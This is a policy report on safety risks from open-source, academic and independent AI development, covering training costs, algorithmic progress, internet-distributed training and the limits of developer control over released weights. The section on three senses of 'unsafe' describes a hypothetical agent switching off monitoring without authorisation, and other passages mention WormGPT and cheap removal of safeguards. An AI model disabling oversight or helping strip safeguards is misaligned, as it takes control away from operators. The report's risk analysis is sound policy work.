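# Open-source, academic and independent AI development: safety risks and policy options

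## Who develops AI outside the large companies

Large companies develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but so do university groups, volunteer collectives, small firms and people working alone. Most developers outside the large companies take a model that somebody else trained and adapt it to their own purposes, using published methods and free code. Anyone who writes a safety rule with a large company in mind assumes that the developer has an address, a budget and a staff. A student with one rented computer may have none of these, and neither may a group of volunteers scattered over several countries.

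### Models, weights and openness

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a program feeds the model a piece of data, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the correct output is the next word of some existing text. After enough repetitions, the weights contain everything the model can do, so anyone with a copy of them and a powerful enough computer can run it.

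Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small amount of data to change what it does. A clinic might fine-tune a general language model on its own reports. A variant that needs less computing power leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. Hobbyists made thousands of these for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, often to imitate a particular artistic style. Many of the same people also quantize models, storing each weight with less precision so that a big model fits on cheaper hardware.

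Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Researchers estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), by their speed and the time they run. Four A100s, common data-centre GPUs each rated at 310 trillion operations per second, could in theory perform about 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. But *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) timed real training runs with default settings and found them about six times slower than the chips' specifications implied.

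An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for someone else to build a comparable system. Someone with only the weights can use and modify a model but cannot find out what code and data were used to train it.

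Most of what now circulates is of this more limited kind. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses the complete download history, from June 2020 to August 2025, of Hugging Face, the main model hub (a website that stores and distributes models). Models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% in 2025, when open-weight downloads first exceeded open-source ones. Everyday usage reflects this shift: People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that "open source", applied to AI, primarily means open weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, think even two categories are too few. They list seven components that a developer can open to varying degrees: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions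 an operator gives a model), operational controls and records, and the people who do the work.

### Four kinds of developer

Large companies train nearly all the models that specialists consider important. Industry accounts for more than 90% of notable models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI identified no notable model of 2024 that originated in academia. The "notable" label is selective and excludes a great many small models, but the count does show who can afford a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

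University groups have limited computing power. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for several days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Only 17% ran pre-training experiments (training a model from scratch), all on models with under a billion parameters. Most used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running existing models and training small ones. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and consists mostly of doctoral students who answered a call on social media.

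Researchers' access to GPUs varies widely. One respondent, at an American liberal arts college, had four consumer GPUs in a desktop machine, while another expected 10,000 top-end GPUs for Switzerland's universities. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), an earlier survey of language-processing researchers in universities and companies, also found large differences. In that survey, 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, and 15 people out of 229 had access to 85.6% of the total. Public programmes fill part of the gap. According to Allen and Taufer, the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. On the shared national machines, however, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023.

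Open collectives are groups of people from many places who build a model together and publish it. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's closed language models. It released GPT-J and the Pythia series, and later became a nonprofit. BigScience was a temporary workshop of about a thousand researchers, coordinated by Hugging Face, which released the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM in 2022. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites BigScience as an example of training openly licensed models on publicly granted supercomputers. Garrido-Merchán classes such collaborations with the fisheries and irrigation systems that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied, where the users of a resource manage it together. In his account, these arrangements differ from a firm or a regulator because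 most of the people whom a rule affects can take part in changing it.

Individuals and very small firms rarely train a large model from scratch, but the models they publish account for a large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of Hugging Face downloads fell from 69.2% in the period up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of downloads going to models from users with no declared affiliation rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. Universities' share stayed at around 9%.

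Much of the independent work consists of converting, compressing or fine-tuning a company's model so that it runs on ordinary machines, which does not show that hobbyists have caught up with the laboratories. Three groups that do this, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together drew over 22% of downloads of recently created models. These downloads can be credited either to the repackager or to the firm that trained the original model, and Longpre and colleagues use each convention in different analyses. They also concede that downloads are at best a proxy for use. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which gave them unusually complete records but also an interest in the subject. Their figures on model size are consistent with the survey of academics: the average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million.

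The table gives the usual case for each kind of developer. Exceptions are common, above all in the columns on legal identity and review.

| Developer | Computing power | Money | Legal identity | Internal review | Usual releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Whole data centres, owned or rented | Investors and revenue, often billions of dollars | Registered company | Legal, security and safety staff, of varying strength | Paid access to models; some firms also publish weights |
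| University group | A handful of GPUs per experiment; shared campus or national machines | Research grants | The university | Ethics board, mainly for studies on human subjects; peer review of papers | Papers, code, small or fine-tuned models |
| Open collective | Donated or publicly granted machine time | Grants, donations, sponsors | None, a host organisation or a nonprofit | Working groups and discussion among members | Weights, code and documentation of the data |
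| Individual or very small firm | One or a few GPUs, or rented hours | Savings, small sales, early investment | A private person, often behind a user name, or a small company | Usually only the developer's own judgement | Adapters and fine-tuned or compressed versions of other people's models |

Institutional developers, such as companies and university groups, are organisations or parts of organisations that a regulator can address and that have a legal identity, staff, a budget and internal review. Independent developers are individuals, informal collectives or very small organisations that build or modify AI systems outside such institutions. The categories defined in statutes seldom match these two.

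### Why "open" does not mean "independent"

In practice the four kinds overlap. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes how academics use the internal clusters of Google, Meta and NVIDIA through joint projects and student internships. Academics also pay for access to commercial models, but they cannot see the weights, which limits the research they can do. Companies also publish papers, code and weights that everyone else builds on. BERT, a text model from Google, and CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text, are among the most downloaded models in Hugging Face's history.

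The strongest open-weight models come from well-funded firms. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, together with a technical report. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, presents the release as a national achievement. The ranking it cites, however, comes from an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, which placed K3 third among all models, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, announced that it would publish the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model soon afterwards. People's Daily reported that by November Moonshot had released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the largest open model in the world.

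Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu are institutional developers, although they have far less revenue than their American rivals. Investors valued Moonshot, a young company, at $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, according to iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*. By October 2026 its valuation had reached roughly $50 billion, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, was close to raising about $12 billion, as Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic* relays from Bloomberg. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu were building data centres on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station. It puts the three companies' combined annualised revenue at about $2 billion, against more than $100 billion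 for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Whether a developer publishes its weights and whether it works outside an institution are separate questions, and every combination occurs. Moonshot is an institution that publishes its weights. Among independent developers, one hobbyist might upload an adapter for anyone to use, while another fine-tunes a downloaded model and keeps it private. Rules aimed at open weights or at large training runs would both apply to Moonshot, but the first would not apply to the private fine-tuner and the second would not apply to either hobbyist.

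### Early counts of general-AI projects

The first systematic attempts to count developers covered only artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects, most of them in universities or companies. Most of the projects published open-source code. The academic projects tended to describe their goal as advancing knowledge and were less likely than the corporate ones to work on safety.

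*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the earlier survey with more sources. Both drew on AGI journals and conferences, previous technical surveys and web searches, and the 2020 survey added readers' suggestions, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. It counted a project as active if there had been any public sign of activity in the previous three years. It classified each project by institution, openness, safety work and other attributes, using only what the project had published about itself.

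The "2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy" identified 72 projects. Private corporations housed 39 of them at least in part, universities housed 15, and seven had no institution. Some projects fell into more than one category. Soar, for example, belonged to both the University of Michigan and a spin-off company. Thirty-three projects had code online, five offered it on request, and the survey found none for the other 34.

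The shift from universities to private corporations since 2017 was modest, and most of the apparent change comes from the search method. The original count for 2017 was 45 projects, of which 20 were academic and 11 belonged to private corporations. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their wider search to 2017, they found 70 projects, 21 in universities and 32 in private corporations. Their search included a company database, so it found more corporate projects. Six of the projects already at work in 2017 were not publicly visible then, so Fitzgerald and colleagues guess that they missed a similar number in 2020.

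Of the 72 projects, 18 had dedicated safety efforts, 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, and four dismissed it. The authors could not tell where the other 38 stood. They admit that silence on a website is weak evidence of neglect, but they still think the overall pattern strongly suggests it. The difference between universities and companies is smaller than their summary implies. Five of the 13 purely academic projects at least acknowledged safety issues, compared with 19 of the 42 purely corporate ones, and one or two more academic projects doing so would close the gap.

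Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless the developers declared AGI as their aim, because there were too many to examine individually. Deep learning went on to produce the language models that dominate the field, which is another reason these surveys are a poor guide to how many people could build or alter a capable system today.

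### Three senses of "unsafe"

In those surveys, safety mainly meant preventing a catastrophe from AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues write that one could happen if someone uses the system maliciously or if humanity fails to control it. For the models that people download and modify now, safety also has to include smaller harms and ordinary malfunctions. A system is unsafe if it helps someone do harm, fails by accident, or acts outside its operator's control.

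Misuse occurs when the operator intends harm and the system works as asked. Nobel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, which criminals built on EleutherAI's open GPT-J model and used to write malware and convincing phishing emails. Safeguards include training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring user accounts.

In an accident, the operator means well but the system makes a mistake. Nobel and colleagues also mention a test at a Boston hospital in which Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading proprietary AI at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases. If a clinic relied on such a model and it missed a disease, the clinic would have needed better testing on patients like its own, since a refusal mechanism would not have helped. Developers can also inherit a defect without knowing it. Investigators found thousands of images of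 child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset after others had already trained popular image generators on it.

Loss of control occurs when a system takes steps its operator did not authorise, or carries on when the operator tries to stop it. This mainly concerns agents, which are programs in which a model issues commands to a computer instead of only producing text. For example, a developer might tell an agent to make some software run faster, and the agent might switch off the monitoring that slows the software down. The developer meant no harm and the agent was competent enough, but nobody had authorised it to switch off the monitoring.

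The operator here is whoever runs the system. With a closed model, the company that trained it usually keeps some control over every use, because each request passes through its servers. With an open-weight model, the operator is the person who downloaded it, and the original developer may not know that person exists. When a downloaded model writes malware on request, it is fully under its operator's control, so this counts as misuse rather than loss of control.

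## What can be trained on a small budget

Training a model from scratch costs far more than adapting one that someone else has released. Computing power is the easiest cost to predict, because a short formula estimates it well.

### The price of a training run

Researchers estimate the training compute of a language model as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those N counts only the parameters in use.

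Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.6 × 10²² operations, or about 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for such a job, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second with well-tuned software, roughly 40% of its rated speed, so 10²³ FLOP takes about 69,000 chip-hours. A team that rented 64 chips would finish in about six and a half weeks. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, with four GPUs, would need about two years, even if all four were H100s and available full-time.

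At $2 per chip-hour the run costs about $140,000, but that rate is out of date. H100 rents rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. Customers who commit for a year pay less, but their rates also rose, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis data cited by Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for rented chips. Prices also vary by supplier. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists rates from $1.49 at the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. At a middle figure of $3, the run would cost about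 $210,000.

| Training compute | H100-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour | At $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 6,900 | $14,000 | $21,000 | $31,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 | $210,000 | $310,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | $1.4 million | $2.1 million | $3.1 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $21 million | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | $210 million | $310 million |

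A well-funded individual could pay for a training run of 10²² FLOP, and a small firm or a large research grant could pay for one of 10²³ FLOP. Training a model of the same generation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute would cost about $40 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

These sums cover a single successful run. They exclude failed runs, smaller preliminary experiments, data and salaries. They also assume that the code uses the chips efficiently. A team whose code ran at a sixth of the chips' rated speed, as default settings did in Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, would pay nearly two and a half times as much.

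### How better methods lower the price

In 2019 OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on computing power to train GPT-2, a language model that was then among the best. The programmer Andrej Karpathy has since trained nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, for $73. The training took three hours on eight H100 GPUs.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like learning algorithms, tries to explain this 600-fold fall. He guesses that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8 from better training data. OpenAI had collected its text from web pages linked by Reddit users, while nanochat used carefully filtered educational material. Byrnes did not check the breakdown in detail, and he says he has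 never trained a language model himself.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The term usually covers gains from better data too, so it is slightly misleading. Estimates of how fast this progress is differ by a factor of twenty, partly because researchers measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measures capability by a model's loss, the error it makes when predicting text. It uses a scaling law that splits the loss into three parts: a floor that no model can get below, an error that shrinks as the model gains parameters, and an error that shrinks as it gets more data. It then treats each parameter and each token as counting for a little more every year, and estimates the yearly rate that best fits past models' results. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence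 Explosion* (2026), the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for its user, but test scores are hard to compare over long periods, since new models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing models and tests on one scale:

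expected score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and *a* sets how steeply scores on a particular test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which let them compare models that had no tests in common. Their main estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year.

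The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a combined test index, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgement is about 60-fold. Unlike the loss-based figure, these slopes include the effect of post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. The author forecasts a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

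Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these estimates with several others. Its author, who contributed to some of them, guesses that the true rate is about 10 times a year once all training is included.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range given | What it tracks | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 6.3 years |
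| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2× to 50× | A common scale for many tests | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | One author's judgement, all training | 3 years |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (forecast) | Lowest compute so far to reach each test level, 2023–2025 | 2.5 to 1.7 years |

A thousandfold fall would cut the cost of a $210 million training run to $210,000. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 2 to 6 times a year, taken from a 2024 study. Governments use the report as a common reference, so officials who rely on it will be planning for the slow end of the table. Even a threefold fall outweighs the recent rise in rents. If rents go up by half in a year while the compute requirement drops by two thirds, the cost still halves. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that, because the compute requirement keeps falling, regulators would have to keep lowering any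 threshold they set in training compute.

All of these estimates are uncertain. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so each trend line is based on a handful of estimated points. Epoch AI gives an extreme example: GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extending that one comparison over a year would give a 240-million-fold improvement. The statistical models assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given moment. The economist Parker Whitfill calculated that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of the published estimates. Developers also increasingly tune models to do well on the tests themselves, which makes test-based rates look faster than the progress users would notice.

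MIRI's way of measuring is the most relevant to a small developer, since someone with $200,000 wants to reach a capability level that others have already reached. But many of the models on those trend lines learned partly from the output of larger models, and the estimates don't include the training of those larger models.

### Why the gains depend on scale

It is also uncertain whether small developers get the same gains as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared small models trained with older and newer methods. The biggest change in the period was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one word after another, to Transformers, which process a whole passage at once and underlie today's language models. The Transformers' advantage grew with compute, from 6.3 times the efficiency of LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

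Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to the largest runs of 2023 and estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times over ten years. The switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from a correction in 2022 to the balance between model size and amount of data. The handful of smaller inventions they examined contributed little. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the decade may have been only 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware in that time.

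A small budget buys far more than 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the small gains at that scale don't mean that low-budget training has barely improved. One H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds and about 10²¹ in a month. A $210,000 run is at the upper end of the study's range, where the gains are large. A more serious limitation is that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so all the findings about runs of 10²³ FLOP are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. The study also took its figure for better data from earlier literature and left out post-training.

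Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most recent progress. One important technique is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces examples or answers for a smaller "student" to imitate. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute, though this excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation lets a developer match existing capabilities cheaply, but it doesn't provide a way to surpass the best existing model.

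### Adapting a model that already exists

Fine-tuning is cheap because it uses little data. Pre-training takes trillions of tokens, while a developer who wants to change how a finished model behaves may need only a few million.

In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 worked problems. Training took under half an hour on 16 H100s, which is at most 8 chip-hours, or about $24 at $3 per chip-hour. The model did better on competition mathematics than o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

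Most of s1's ability came from models that other companies had already paid to train. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.4 million H100-hours, which would cost about $7 million at $3 an hour. If each of the 1,000 examples was 5,000 tokens long and the program went through them five times, the fine-tuning added about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one part in 700,000 of the total. The worked solutions in the examples came from one of Google's Gemini models. Fine-tuning on them trained the model to use knowledge it already had, at greater length and with more checking, so the same examples would have been useless for a network with random weights.

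With nanochat, Karpathy trained a model from scratch for $73, and it had the abilities of a 2019 model. Muennighoff and colleagues spent about a third as much to train a strong open-weight model further, and the result outperformed a leading company's recent product, at least in mathematics. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and the first reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10 times more compute on science and mathematics tests. The low cost of post-training also helps people who want to remove a model's safeguards.

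Larger models cost more to adapt. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 18 of them, and in practice a developer would rent three eight-chip servers for about $72 an hour. Fine-tuning needs extra memory. A small firm can afford this for a few days, but a hobbyist with one graphics card has to choose a much smaller model.

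### Training over the internet

People who cannot afford a cluster can try to pool their machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from large companies' training runs that are spread over several of their own data centres. Companies can lay fast cables between their sites, but volunteers have to use ordinary internet connections.

Connection speed matters because chips normally exchange data constantly during training. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds a full copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own share of the data. The gradient is a list of proposed changes, with one number for every parameter, and all the machines average their gradients before continuing. In a data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A typical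 home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at this speed a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train.

Developers have several ways to cut the traffic, and they often combine them:

- **Exchanging less often.** With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each machine takes up to 500 training steps alone before it shares its accumulated changes. This cuts traffic 500-fold with a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of machines: going from one to eight costs as much as a 1.5-fold cut in compute, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 machines suggests that they would need six times the compute of a single site.
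- **Sending less each time.** Machines can round each number in the gradient to 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes. They save up whatever they left out and add it to a later message.
- **Working while sending.** If machines share one part of the model while they train the rest, the chips spend less time waiting.
- **Splitting the model.** Each machine can hold only a few layers and pass its results to the next. Consumer graphics cards can then join in, since none of them has to hold the whole model. As a model gets wider, the calculation in each layer grows with the square of the width but the traffic grows only in proportion to it, so large models suffer less from slow connections.

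Prime Intellect, a start-up that organises such runs, used the first two methods for INTELLECT-1. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which is 6 × 10²² FLOP by the formula. Machines worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Epoch AI rates the model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that Alibaba trained conventionally with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. Spreading the work out therefore does not seem to have ruined the model, although one comparison cannot show exactly how much it reduced quality.

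Other projects have tried larger models or different methods. Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. Pluralis Research trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model split across machines in a volunteer network. By December 2025, Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model on its Templar network. Templar was then running at about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, equivalent to 2,250 H100s at the rate assumed earlier. If it sustained that rate, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months.

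Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning suits scattered machines particularly well. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating attempts takes most of the computation, and machines can do it separately with a copy of the model that is a few training steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had more than 800 machines generate attempts for an existing 32-billion-parameter model. It then ran the larger INTELLECT-3 project, which also adapted an existing model, in one place.

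According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs done from scratch over the internet used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the biggest models of 2025. The compute used in these internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

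Whether they continue depends on how many machines people contribute, since Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the limit soon. The largest volunteer project so far, Folding@home, simulates how proteins fold. At its peak it could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips would support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But miners earn coins for their work, and no training network has shown that it can pay contributors on that scale. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, though it could produce larger open models than any that exist outside companies today.

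### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

These costs apply to the kind of AI that people build now. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a different kind of learning algorithm could need so little hardware that one person could train a superintelligence, a system that reasons much better and faster than humans in nearly every field.

Byrnes notes that no language model can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and he expects that no amount of further training will change this. People can do it, so he concludes that some algorithm must be able to. Byrnes thinks most of human intelligence comes from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random. Its design has to fit into a small genome. People used the same design, which evolved on the savannah, to invent farming,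 science and rockets, so in his view it must contain a fairly simple and very general method that nobody has discovered yet.

Algorithms differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute, as LSTMs and Transformers did. Byrnes infers that the costs of language models can't be used to estimate the costs of their successor. He guesses, based on his own views of what the brain computes, that a human-level system could be trained and run on one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the training compute that language models took in 2022. Google's PaLM, a large 2022 model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A thousandth of that would cost around $5,000 at $3 per H100-hour.

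He also thinks that once the new algorithm does anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of work would take it to superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could then train a superintelligent system, and knowing where all the large data centres are would help governments only a little.

One objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable fields, but replies that important ideas can be simple in hindsight and still take decades to find, and that the brain proves there is something left to discover. His reply supports the existence of a better algorithm more than the claim that a gaming GPU would be enough. That claim depends on how much computation the brain does, and Byrnes writes that nobody knows how the cortex works.

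In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt replies that he expects people to find a weaker and less efficient version of the algorithm first, perhaps one needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Companies with large clusters could make that version useful long before anyone could run an efficient one at home, and they might combine it with language models. He also doubts that progress from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one would be quick. Judging by AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, he estimates that this step would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

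Byrnes answers that an unfinished version of the brain's method would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would notice it until it was nearly complete. Another commenter objects that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method is probably a collection of many improvements. Someone else replies that rats may already have all the important ones, in which case engineers would only have to make the system bigger.

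The history of language models gives Greenblatt some support. The Transformer, the best recent example of a new algorithm replacing an old one, had a modest advantage in small experiments that grew with scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Reasoning training would probably not have helped a model as weak as GPT-2. Researchers who need large experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones cannot do all their work on a small amount of hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that methods and compute grew together, so some of the progress credited to better methods may have come from more compute. It also lists ways around the need for large experiments, such as predicting large runs more accurately from small ones or finding approaches that depend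 less on compute.

Byrnes draws a different lesson from the same history in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. He takes this as a sign that people get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they find a new approach, and so would quickly make a brain-like algorithm cheap. He calls this evidence weak, and I agree, because his prediction concerns an algorithm that would not learn by imitating human text and might not scale like a language model.

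The disagreement affects how much warning anyone would get. Greenblatt expects that someone with a much bigger cluster would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming GPU could train a superintelligence. Byrnes thinks an algorithm could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run.

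## How open releases become unsafe systems in other hands

Anyone can already download a capable model that somebody else paid to train. Before such a model causes harm, it usually passes through five stages: the developer publishes it, other people copy it, someone modifies it, someone connects it to tools, and an operator uses it. The developer has almost complete control over publication but almost none over how the operator uses the model.

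### What the developer still controls

Before publication, the developer chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, tests it and decides who gets it first. These choices matter more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot add protection later. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore put much of the work of preventing harm before release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a company that publishes the open-weight GLM models and so has an interest in showing that open release is manageable.

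Once a model's weights are public, people can copy and share them like any other file. The developer or the model hub can delete the download page, but existing copies will still work. These copies run without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch them off or send them corrections. Limiting downloads to approved people helps only if none of them share the file. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

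A model's licence still applies legally to copies of the model, but in practice it often fails to restrict how they are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. People who upload a modified model may also leave out the original's restrictions, so the next user doesn't see them.

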